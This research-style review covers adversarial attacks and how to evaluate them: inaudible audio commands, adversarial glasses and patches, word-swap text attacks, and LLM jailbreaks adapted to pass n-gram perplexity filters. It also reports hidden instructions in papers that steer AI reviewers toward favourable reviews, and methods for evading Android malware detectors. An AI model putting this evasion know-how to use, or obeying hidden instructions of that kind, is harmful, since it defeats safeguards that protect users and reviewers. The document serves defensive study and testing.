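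That similarity figure is a poor proxy for what a listener would notice. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that people could easily hear the perturbations in earlier attacks of this kind, and that those attacks failed when played through the air. Qin and colleagues placed their changes where louder parts of the recording drown them out. The changes were effectively inaudible in their listening study, and every attack still made the system transcribe the full sentence they had chosen. They also made versions that worked under simulated room acoustics, a step towards an attack through a real loudspeaker.

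Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious a near-perfect copy of a clean recording would be than a brief burst of noise, and say the answer depends on where the device is. A song that starts playing by itself at night may worry people more than a second of static, even if the recording is faithful. The attacker needs the whole event to seem normal, and a listening test with headphones does not measure that.

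### Printed glasses and stickers

The best-known physical attack in this tier uses glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned frames for about 22 cents each and stuck them onto real glasses. Three of the researchers wore them in front of a camera, in a room without outside windows, and tried to fool two face recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143.

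- To dodge recognition, the wearer only had to be taken for someone else. In five of the six tests this worked in at least 97% of the images. In the sixth it worked in 80%, and only with larger frames.
- To impersonate someone, the wearer had to be recognised as one particular person, whom the researchers had picked at random. Four of the six attempts worked in 88% to 100% of the images and the other two in about 16%.

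Sharif and colleagues wanted the attack to escape the notice of anyone at the scene or watching the camera feed, but they left testing this with people to later work. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) reported that test and introduced a way of designing frames based on many examples of real ones. Each of 301 participants saw 15 real patterns and 15 attack patterns, all on frames of the same shape, and judged whether each pattern was real or produced by an algorithm.

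| Frames | Judged real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| New attack, all frames | 47% |
| New attack, one pair that must hide many different people | 38% |
| 2016 attack, printed frames | 34% |
| 2016 attack, digital images only | 31% |

Participants rejected 39% of the real designs, so an attack pattern only needs to do as well as a real one. On average, even the new frames did worse than that, but an attacker can generate many pairs and wear the best. The most convincing 26% of the new digital patterns did as well as the better half of the real ones, as did 14% of the patterns designed for printing. The row for frames that must hide many people shows that participants found these patterns less believable, though ten pairs were enough to let over 90% of people dodge recognition, including people whose photographs the researchers had not used to design them.

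The study asked people about pictures of frames, whereas a guard sees someone wearing them. Plenty of people wear loud glasses, and a guard might find a pattern ugly without suspecting an attack. But a guard may also notice things that no frames can hide. In 2016, the network took a 41-year-old male impersonator for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of the images. A guard who saw her photograph on the screen would stop him immediately. Gilmer and colleagues therefore argue that an intruder at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which fools the guard as well as the camera. The glasses are more useful against a blacklist, because a successful dodge produces no match for the guard to check.

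Guards also limit how often an intruder can try. Sharif and colleagues remark that a success rate of 16% may be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. Suppose that the camera accepts the intruder with probability $p$ on each visit, that a guard catches the intruder with probability $q$, independently of the camera, and that nobody who has been caught can return. An intruder who keeps coming back eventually gets in unnoticed with probability

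$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q}$$

With $p = 0.16$ and no guard ($q = 0$), the intruder always gets in eventually. A guard who notices one visit in ten lowers the chance to 59%, and one who notices half of them lowers it to 14%, so even an inattentive observer is useful if the attack needs several tries.

It is harder to judge whether an observer would find a sticker suspicious. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown et al. (2017) designed a printed patch that makes a classifier report an object of the attacker's choice. When they put a "toaster" patch on a table, the classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. The attacker does not need to know the scene, lighting or camera angle in advance, and anyone could download such a patch and print it.

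The patch is visible and does not look like any real object. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, nonetheless calls it "arguably inconspicuous". That may be right where stickers are common, such as on a laptop or a lamp post, since a person has no reason to connect a colourful sticker with a camera's mistake. On an otherwise bare table in a secure building, someone would probably pick it up. A single rating of how suspicious the patch looks would therefore be of little use, because whether it passes unnoticed depends on where it is placed.

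### What readers notice in altered text

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether readers notice the word swaps that many text attacks rely on. They used nine published attacks to alter film and business reviews of up to 50 words and recruited 378 adults. Each participant first read five altered texts and five originals from other reviews, one at a time, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it.

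Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. For altered texts, the rate ranged from 46.5% to 68.5% depending on the attack. When participants suspected a text, they also marked the words they believed had changed, and found 45.28% of the words that had. In a separate task, where they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38%.

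Suspicion depended strongly on how clear the text was. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the rate for the originals. Suspicion also rose with the number of altered words. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that these attacks would be less effective against systems where people read the text than the usual tests suggest.

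That conclusion holds for these nine attacks, but an attacker in this tier has more freedom. The attacks all replace individual words in an existing text, whereas a spammer can write a clear new message with no earlier meaning to preserve.

The participants were also unusually alert. The questionnaire had explained what computer-altered text was, and half of the texts in the first task were altered. Suppose instead that one message in a thousand is altered and that readers keep the same rates of suspicion. Among 1,000 messages they would wrongly suspect about 214 genuine ones and would catch the altered one 60% of the time. Fewer than 3 in every 1,000 suspicions would be correct:

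$$\frac{0.6033}{0.6033 + 999 \times 0.2143} \approx 0.0028$$

Nobody could work through that many false alarms, and real readers would soon stop raising them. So a 60% detection rate in the study does not mean readers would stop 60% of attacks in practice.

### Perplexity as a proxy for suspicion

Paying people to read every candidate text is slow, so researchers often use perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a program that predicts each word from the words before it. If the program gives the $k$ words it has to predict the probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_k$, then

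$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{P_i}\right)^{1/k}$$

If each of four words has a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, as if the program were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Replace one of them with a word that has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the perplexity becomes

$$(10 \times 10 \times 10 \times 100{,}000)^{1/4} = 100$$

In a text of forty such words, the same replacement would raise the perplexity only from 10 to about 12.6. A filter that averages over a whole message can therefore miss a short stretch of nonsense.

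*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity to compare jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. Some jailbreaks read like ordinary messages and others contain strings of gibberish, so their published success rates were not comparable. Boreiko and colleagues applied the same filter to every attack, requiring perplexity to stay below a limit in every run of eight consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt.

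The predictions come from simple counting. To estimate how likely one token is to follow another, the filter looks up how often the pair occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens and divides by how often the first token occurs:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

The table of token pairs adds one to each pair's count, so that a pair missing from the collection does not get a probability of zero. Unlike a neural network, the table gives the same result whichever model is under attack, and anyone can see which pair of tokens made a prompt fail.

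They set the limit at 38,276, which lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. The limit is very lenient. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs. If a typical pair has a probability of 1 in 100, three of the seven could each have a probability of 1 in 10 million and the window would still pass.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests. Two of the attacks, PRS and GCG, originally produced very unnatural text, and the filter stopped almost all of it. The researchers then adapted every attack to search only among prompts that pass. The average success rates were:

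| Attack | No limit on perplexity | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS and GCG remained the two most successful attacks, ahead of the three that are designed to produce fluent text. Anyone who had tested the filter only against the original versions would have thought it had solved the problem.

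The filter also had a modest effect on the computation an attack needed. In a smaller test on Meta's Llama 2 7B, it reduced the success rate of PRS from 90% to 62% and raised the median computation per attack by about half. Boreiko and colleagues also tried a filter that used the perplexity computed by Llama 2 itself. The success rate was again 62%, but the attack needed nearly seven times as much computation as with no filter. A tester with a fixed amount of computation might have stopped early and reported that the second filter was stronger.

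A stricter limit helps more but also rejects more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the limit until only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on that model. Even the lenient limit rejected 69% of the test requests when translated into Finnish and 29% when translated into German, compared with 0.3% in English, because the collection was meant to contain only English.

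A Finnish reader would find nothing odd about those sentences. Perplexity measures how rare a text is in a particular collection, which overlaps only partly with what makes a person suspicious. It also misses fluent text that is suspicious for what it says, such as a well-written email from a bank asking for a password. In many jailbreaks, no person reads the prompt before the model answers it. A perplexity limit is then a filter that the attacker has to pass, and the attack belongs in this tier only if someone is watching.

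### Instructions hidden in ordinary documents

People increasingly use language models to summarise or assess documents, and a document that looks normal on the screen can contain text meant only for the model. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding such text in 17 research papers on a public preprint server. It consisted of short instructions, in white or tiny letters, for AI tools to review the paper favourably. A human reviewer would see an ordinary paper, but one who pasted it into a chatbot would also paste in the instructions.

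In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, used the same trick and caught reviewers who had used a chatbot after agreeing not to. They hid instructions in the papers they sent out, which led chatbots to include telltale phrases in the reviews.

These reviewers are about as good as any observers a defender could hope for, since they know the subject, may spend hours on the paper and can reject it. These advantages don't help, because the model receives text from the file that reviewers can't see on the page. A perplexity filter would not help much either, since the hidden instruction can be a plain English sentence.

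The defence is to give both the same input. As with invisible characters, software can read the text from an image of the page. It can then remove any words that appear only in the file, which the reviewer cannot see, or show them to the reviewer. Very pale letters remain a problem, because a program may be able to read them in the image when a person cannot.

### Testing observers, and telling them what the machine received

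To find out whether people would notice an attack, a tester has to recreate the conditions in which they would encounter it. Guards should be doing their normal work, and readers should be reading for their usual reasons, without a warning that some inputs are fake. Altered inputs should be rare. The tester can tell participants about the attacks afterwards. The report should include both how often people noticed the attack in time to stop it and how often they raised the alarm over ordinary inputs, because the first figure is hard to interpret without the second.

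Defenders can also make attacks easier to notice. Carlini and colleagues consider a device that beeps, vibrates or flashes whenever it accepts a voice command. They calculate that cancelling out the beep with another sound would be nearly impossible. But people get used to beeps and ignore them. A spoken confirmation such as "ordering four televisions" gives the listener much more information than a beep, though it may annoy people who give many commands a day. Either signal helps only if someone is there to hear it and can still cancel the command.

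Asking for confirmation is a stronger defense, but the attacker's recording can also contain a hidden "yes". Carlini and colleagues therefore looked at audio puzzles that are supposed to be easy for people and hard for computers. Already in 2016, Google's speech recognition perfectly transcribed more than half of the puzzles from one service and more than two thirds from another.

Carlini and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise distorted commands without involving the user. It caught 99.8% of commands like those in its training data and wrongly rejected 0.2% of genuine ones. It had not been trained on the commands made with full knowledge of Sphinx, and it caught 69% of those. They warn that an attacker might design commands to get past the classifier, and that such commands might also sound more like normal speech. An announcement does not require the device to recognise the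 attack, because it tells the listener what the device is about to do, whatever sound triggered it. Its value depends on how many people cancel a command they never gave, which a tester can measure by having the device announce a few false commands.

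## Content-constrained inputs: spam, malware and other payloads

A spammer who wants to sell watches faces only a content constraint and can send any message that sells them. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of images that spammers composed from scratch to get past filters. These images have no original, so it makes no sense to ask how far they depart from one.

People have to judge whether an advertisement or a troll's picture conveys its content, whereas the test for malware is what it does when it runs. A phishing email must pass both tests, because the reader must believe the message and the link must work.

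A spam advertisement usually becomes less effective gradually as the attacker disguises it more heavily, but a single wrong instruction introduced while disguising malware can stop it from starting.

### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. The owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and measuring some features of a message may also reduce the owner's gain. The spammer gains when spam gets through but loses some of that gain with every change, because changes make the message less valuable. A spammer will therefore not disguise a message so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product.

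The filter in their study is naive Bayes, a linear filter that takes its weights from word counts. Each word adds

$$\log \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{spam})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{ordinary mail})}$$

to the score, so a word that is ten times as common in spam as in ordinary mail adds about 2.3 points. If a message $x$ exceeds the filter's threshold by $\text{gap}(x)$, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes $S$ that closes the gap:

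$$\min_{S} \sum_{i \in S} W_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i \ge \text{gap}(x)$$

Here $W_i$ is the cost of change $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the number of points it takes off the score. Suppose a message is 3 points over the filter's threshold. One change would take off 3 points and cost 5 cents in lost sales, another would take off 2 points for 2 cents, and a third would take off 1 point for 1 cent. The spammer makes the two cheaper changes, which cost 3 cents together, if getting the message through is worth more than that.

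A filter owner who can predict these changes can work out which innocent-looking messages are probably disguised spam. In experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, a filter that did this greatly outperformed an ordinary one. The spammer can then respond, but Dalvi and colleagues mostly analyse a single move by each side, because the full game is too large to solve. With only five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible messages and $2^{32}$, or over four billion, possible filters. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, later studied whether the repeated game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own strategy.

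Dalvi and colleagues also assume that the spammer knows the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption. Their spammer can only submit test messages and see whether the filter blocks them. The spammer has an ideal sales pitch $x^a$ and pays for every departure from it:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\, |x_i - x_i^a|$$

The cost $a_i$ is higher for some features than for others. Removing the product's name, for example, hurts sales more than removing most other words. The ideal pitch resembles a starting point but does not restrict what the spammer may send. A message that shares no words with it is still allowed but has a higher cost.

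Lowd and Meek proved that a spammer can evade a linear filter without learning much about it. If the features are yes-or-no and all changes count equally, the spammer can find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Yet even finding out whether a given word ever affects the filter's decision is NP-hard. Keeping a filter's weights secret therefore gives little protection if spammers can test messages freely.

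Some designers build a defence against a disguise they have already seen. In 2006, D. Sculley and colleagues built a filter for spam with misspelled words. It compares short sequences of characters instead of whole words, and allows some characters to differ. The four-character sequences in "viagra", for example, are "viag", "iagr" and "agra", and those in "v1agra" are "v1ag", "1agr" and "agra". Only one sequence is identical in both, but all three match if one character may differ. This works because of the content constraint, since readers can decode a misspelling only if it keeps most of the word. The filter does nothing against a spammer who rewrites the pitch in other words or puts it in an image.

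### Problem space and feature space

In a filter that looks at words, changing a feature means changing a word, but malware detectors often use features much further removed from the program itself. To explain what this means for an attacker, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the problem space, which is the set of real objects such as apps, from the feature space, which is the set of numerical descriptions the classifier receives. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an app $z$ into its description $x = \varphi(z)$.

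DREBIN, a 2014 Android malware detector, is the standard example. It represents each app as a long list of zeros and ones, each recording whether the app contains a particular permission, web address, component or call to a system function. A linear classifier then scores the list.

An attacker who knows the weights can easily calculate a list that DREBIN would accept, but producing an app with that list is difficult. Many different apps share the same list, and some lists belong to no useful app. For instance, an app that contains the call for sending text messages but lacks the permission cannot send any. So $\varphi$ has no inverse. It is not differentiable either, because code changes in whole instructions, so the score has no gradient with respect to the program. This problem hardly arises with photographs, because any set of allowed pixel values is a picture.

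Pierazzi and colleagues argue that anyone who designs an attack on real objects should state four constraints:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. An attacker might, for example, be able to add code but not remove it.
- **Preserved semantics** covers what the object must still do or mean after the change.
- **Plausibility** requires the object to look real to a person who inspects it.
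- **Robustness to preprocessing** requires the change to survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of unused code from a program or noise from a recording.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so they define preserved semantics by a set of tests $\Upsilon$. The original $z$ and the altered version $z'$ count as equivalent if they give the same result on every test:

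$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![z']\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for all } \tau \in \Upsilon$$

Of the four, only preserved semantics expresses the payload constraint, and it is stricter than the tier requires. A malware author may write a new program that steals the same passwords in a different way, but that program would fail a test for identical behaviour. Plausibility matters for malware only if an analyst will look at the file.

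### Side-effect features

Attackers who change one feature of a program often have to change others to keep it working. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If the attacker applies a sequence of transformations $T$ to produce a feature change $\delta$, the detector actually receives

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ contains the side effects. Suppose that a linear detector gives an app a score of 1.5 and blocks anything above 0. The attacker wants to add a feature with weight −2, which would bring the score down to −0.5. But the code that contains this feature depends on other code, and the attacker has to add that as well. It brings in two more features, with weights 0.7 and −0.1. The final score is

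$$1.5 - 2 + 0.7 - 0.1 = 0.1$$

and the detector still blocks the app. Side effects can also help the attacker by chance. They are hard to calculate in advance, because the same piece of code can have different side effects in different apps.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real object, such as a working app, can exist only if some permitted change to the object's feature list would fool the classifier. A detector that resisted every permitted change would therefore resist every such attack. The reverse does not hold, because a detector may misclassify many feature lists that nobody can turn into a working app, so tests on feature lists alone can make it look weaker than it is.

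### The attack on DREBIN

To test whether attackers could overcome these obstacles in practice, Pierazzi and colleagues collected 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They trained two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM, on two thirds of the apps. Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weight more evenly across features, as some early spam filters did. Their attacker knew everything about the detector and added code from harmless apps to malicious ones. The added code never ran, which was meant to keep the malware's behaviour unchanged.

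The paper tested its attacks only on malware that the detector already caught. DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, but Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, caught only 4,108. Sec-SVM therefore missed 31% of malware before any attack, compared with 10% for DREBIN. The paper attributes the poorer performance partly to the defence itself and partly to difficulties in training its version of Sec-SVM.

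| Detector | Attacker's aim | Apps built without tool errors | Share of those that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Just below the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | Well below the threshold | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just below the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Well below the threshold | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes apps that the attack failed to build. Counting those apps as failures, the rate was between 73% and 90%. The failures came from bugs in a program analysis tool, which a determined attacker might be able to fix.

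Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, as its designers had intended. But the altered apps were close in size and similar statistics to those that evaded DREBIN, and the great majority stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the protection Sec-SVM provides. An attacker whose software adds features automatically can add a few more with very little extra effort.

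### Altered apps that no longer worked

Pierazzi and colleagues ran a smoke test on the altered apps by installing and starting them on an emulator. This can show that an app starts, but malware often works in the background, so an app may pass even if it no longer steals anything.

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, repeated the attack on 100 malicious apps. The original code built only four altered apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, far fewer than the 2019 paper reports. They traced this to an incompatibility between two parts of the software and repaired it, but had to make a second repair before any of the apps would run. They also tested apps released with another published attack, ADE, and apps made with their own attack, DroidBreaker. In the strictest test, they ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes each and compared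 the system functions the two called.

| Attack | Passed a smoke test | Ran without fatal errors | Kept the observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after the first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after the second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
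| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Scano and colleagues give 38 rather than 32 for the repaired attack. On either count, the smoke test passed many apps that had lost some of their behaviour. After the first repair, it passed all 100 apps, but none of the 50 the researchers examined further could run.

The last column is also only an approximate count of working malware. An app fails if one of the monitored calls is missing, even if it still does the same damage another way. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures came from the limits of the monitoring software, and the other two apps broke even when unpacked and reassembled without changes. The test can also pass an app whose payload no longer works, because four minutes may be too short to trigger a payload that waits for a particular date or a command from its owner.

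The repeat also shows how large side effects can be. Before an app was assembled, the repaired attack's count of changed features averaged 5.0 against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM. In the finished apps, the averages were 20.7 and 26.6. DroidBreaker predicts side effects more accurately and evaded both detectors every time, with an average of 1.0 changed feature against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. Its apps grew by 0.17%, compared with 24% for the repaired attack. The older code's low success rate therefore reflected flaws in that code more than the robustness of the detectors.

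Scano and colleagues also submitted apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 commercial scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original malware and 13% flagged the altered versions, after at most ten queries per app. In a control, giving the file a new signature without changing the code reduced the figure to 22%, so the new signature alone accounts for roughly a third of the drop.

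### Detectors in a 2025 competition

A competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning compared Android malware detectors under common rules. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), the winners' paper, reports the results. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022. A detector qualified only if it flagged at most 1% of harmless apps, since users soon abandon a scanner that keeps blocking ordinary software.

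In one track, the attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 entries in the feature list and see the detector's scores. In another, the attacker had to produce working apps but knew nothing about the detector or its features. The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught.

| Detector | Harmless apps flagged | Unaltered malware | 25 entries changed | 100 entries changed | Altered working apps |
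|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

C-PCT is a neural network trained on data in chronological stages. DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of differently trained networks until one meets a condition for deciding. DeepTrust won the feature-list track by a wide margin, yet four in five malicious apps got past it when the attacker could change 100 entries. Its developers did not officially enter it in the track with working apps, but ran that test themselves.

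DeepTrust did far better against working apps than against altered feature lists, possibly because the need to keep an app working ruled out the most damaging changes, or because the attacker in the working-app track knew much less. The limit of 100 changes also does not reflect what malware authors do. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that an author would care how many of the defender's features a change affects. On the competition's dataset, DroidBreaker changed an average of 328 components per app when it could only query the detector, and it evaded Sec-SVM 95% of the time within ten queries. Scano and colleagues did not test DeepTrust, so DeepTrust's 77.7% may not hold up against a stronger attack.

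Much of DeepTrust's robustness comes from adversarial training, which *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) also describes as promising. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues measured its effect on a single network by altering feature lists during training. This takes little compute, though many of the altered lists may not match any working app. Adversarial training raised the network's detection rate from 15.3% to 31.4% with 25 entries changed, and from 5.2% to 10.0% with 100 changed. It also raised the share of harmless apps flagged from 0.38% to 1.06%, just over the competition's limit, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more apps of every kind. Comparing the network with and without adversarial training at the same false alarm rate would show how much.

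### Defences that use the payload

Malware authors can add harmless material to a program more easily than they can remove the part that does the damage. A monotonic classifier takes advantage of this, because adding a feature can never lower its score. Write $x \le x'$ if $x'$ has every feature that $x$ has, and possibly more. The classifier's score $f$ then satisfies

$$x \le x' \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x')$$

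For a linear classifier, this means that no feature may have a negative weight. If the payload's features alone exceed the threshold, the detector will flag every program that contains them, however much harmless code surrounds them. The attack on DREBIN only added features, so it could not have got a detected app past such a classifier.

This protection makes the detector less accurate. Incer and colleagues built a monotonic detector for Windows malware in 2018. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, its detection rate was on average 13% lower and it produced many false alarms. A monotonic classifier has to ignore all evidence that a program is harmless. For example, a banking app may read text messages to find a login code, as some malware does. An ordinary detector can clear the app because it also contains features that are common in banking software and rare in malware, but a monotonic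 detector can't count those features in the app's favour.

The guarantee also covers only additions. DroidBreaker can hide features as well as add them, and hiding a feature may lower a monotonic score. The designer therefore has to choose features that an attacker can't easily hide or replace, which Pierazzi and colleagues note takes considerable manual work. They add that an attacker might insert a very small piece of malicious code into a harmless app. If that piece has too few suspicious features to exceed the threshold on its own, the guarantee does not apply.

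A defender can also choose features that are hard to change, whether or not the classifier is monotonic. In Lowd and Meek's model, this means giving weight to features with a high $a_i$. A spammer can easily replace an adjective, but customers still need somewhere to send their money, and setting up a new payment account takes time. At first, such features may catch less spam than the wording does, since wording can be very informative before anyone tries to disguise it, but they lose less of their effectiveness once spammers adapt.

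Gilmer and colleagues observe that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if attackers have little financial reason to evade it. Companies might use one against known malware from unsophisticated authors, or to send suspicious files to the right analyst, which saves time even if a skilled malware author could evade the detector.

### Counting working attacks and their cost

Testers should count an altered program that evades detection but no longer does harm as a failed attack. Scano and colleagues make this correction for AdvDroidZero, an earlier attack that needs only query access. Its success rate against DREBIN falls from 84% to 48% once they allow for apps that stopped working properly. They estimated the share of working apps from a random sample and multiplied the success rate by it. This is accurate only if evasion and breakage are unrelated, and they may well be related,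 since heavier changes can make an app both harder to detect and more likely to break. It is safer to run every app that evades the detector and count those that still deliver the payload.

The test should check directly for the damage. For an app that steals contacts, the tester can put fake contacts on an isolated phone and check whether the app tries to send them out. The original malware has to pass the same test first, because it may already do nothing if its owner has shut down the server that receives the data.

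For spam, the equivalent test is whether people who see the message understand the offer and would still respond to it. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of a spammer's plain messages, and one reader in 1,000 buys. A million messages then produce 10 sales. If a heavy disguise gets 50% through but only one reader in 20,000 buys, a million messages produce 25 sales. The disguise gets 50 times as many messages past the filter but increases sales only two and a half times.

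Testers can express the attacker's cost in a similar way. If an attempt costs $c$, a share $s$ of attempts evades the detector, and a share $v$ of those still works, then the average cost of one working attack is

$$\frac{c}{s \times v}$$

By the corrected figures, an attacker with many malicious apps to choose from would need about two attempts per success with AdvDroidZero against DREBIN. On the newer apps from the competition's dataset, where its corrected success rate is 18%, the attacker would need between five and six. The cost $c$ should include computing time, queries and any accounts the attacker loses. Testers should also measure how long a successful variant goes undetected once the defender starts retraining, because the attacker has only that long to earn the money back.

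## Unconstrained inputs: no restriction on what is submitted

An attack is unconstrained when nobody is watching and the input does not need any particular content. In Gilmer and colleagues' stolen-phone example, the thief can hold anything up to the camera of a phone that unlocks by face recognition.

The phone has a correct response to every input, because it should unlock for its owner and stay locked for everything else, including static. An ordinary image classifier has no equivalent of staying locked. A network trained on ImageNet divides 100% of its confidence among a thousand labels, whatever picture it receives, and none of those labels is right for static. A tester who allows any input therefore has to decide what counts as an error.

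### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that people cannot recognise but that a network labels with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm that stored the highest-scoring picture found so far for each label. In each round, it altered stored pictures at random, ran the results through the network, and replaced the stored picture for any label on which a new picture scored higher.

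For each of the ten digits, the program needed fewer than 50 rounds to turn random pixels into static that a classifier of handwritten digits labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder, with a median confidence across the thousand labels of about 22% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 labels reached 99%. A second version of the program drew regular patterns instead of setting each pixel separately, and its median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns contained a fragment of the object named by the label, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

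Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the networks learn the features that separate one class from another, rather than what a whole baseball looks like. A network can then assign the same label to a huge region of possible images, most of it far from any photograph in the training data.

No label is correct for these pictures, so the network's mistake is giving any label high confidence. It should give each of the thousand labels a probability of about 0.1%. This mistake is harmless if a photo album files static under "baseball", but it makes a lock useless if static can open it.

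Nguyen and colleagues tried to defend against the regular patterns by adding a class for meaningless pictures and retraining. For digits, they retrained 15 times, until the new class made up a quarter of the training set, but the program still found meaningless patterns that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the new class, because people had made them with the same kind of pattern generator. The network had learned to detect the generator, so an attacker might fool it much more easily with pictures made another way.

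### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, avoided the problem of missing labels by excluding pictures without a clear one. They proposed a contest in which a classifier must tell birds from bicycles, and only pictures that obviously show one or the other count. The organisers would discard pictures such as random noise or a bird riding a bicycle. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, explain that they wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders.

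At least three people judge each submitted picture, and all of them must be certain that it shows one class and not the other. The bird or bicycle has to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off. Toys and paintings don't count, but photorealistic computer graphics do.

The rules for defenders are:

- The classifier answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". One wrong answer on a valid picture breaks the defence, but abstaining on an attacker's picture costs nothing.
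- On a private set of clean pictures, the classifier must answer at least 80% and get all of those answers right.
- Attackers receive the trained model and all its code.
- A new defence must already withstand every picture that attackers have submitted against earlier ones.

A review board puts a small prize on the most promising defences. Each team of attackers may submit up to ten attacks a day, and the organisers publish all of them weekly so that anyone can check the judges' decisions. The first defence to last 90 days wins half the total prize money.

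The option to abstain makes "no mistakes at all" a reasonable goal. Let $V$ be the set of valid pictures, $y(x)$ the label the judges give to picture $x$, and $D$ the clean pictures. A winning classifier $f$ must satisfy two conditions:

$$f(x) \in \{y(x),\ \text{abstain}\} \ \text{ for every } x \in V, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[f(x) = y(x)\right] \ge 0.8$$

The classifier can meet the first condition by abstaining when a picture is unlike those it handles well. Without abstention, it would have to give the right answer for every bird and bicycle that anyone could photograph or render, however odd the angle or lighting. The second condition stops a designer from winning with a program that always abstains. It also rules out a program that answers only for pictures it has stored, because the private test pictures are new to it.

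Outside the contest, someone has to deal with the cases on which a classifier abstains. If a social network receives a million pictures a day and its filter abstains on 20% of them, people have to check 200,000 pictures a day. Attackers could increase that number, because the contest's rules set no limit on abstention under attack. In a driverless car, there is often nobody to decide instead. If the car brakes whenever its classifier abstains, attackers can easily stop it by causing an abstention.

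The contest is called "unrestricted", but its attackers are content-constrained because every picture they submit must show an unmistakable bird or bicycle. A classifier could therefore win even if it labelled images of static "bicycle" with complete confidence.

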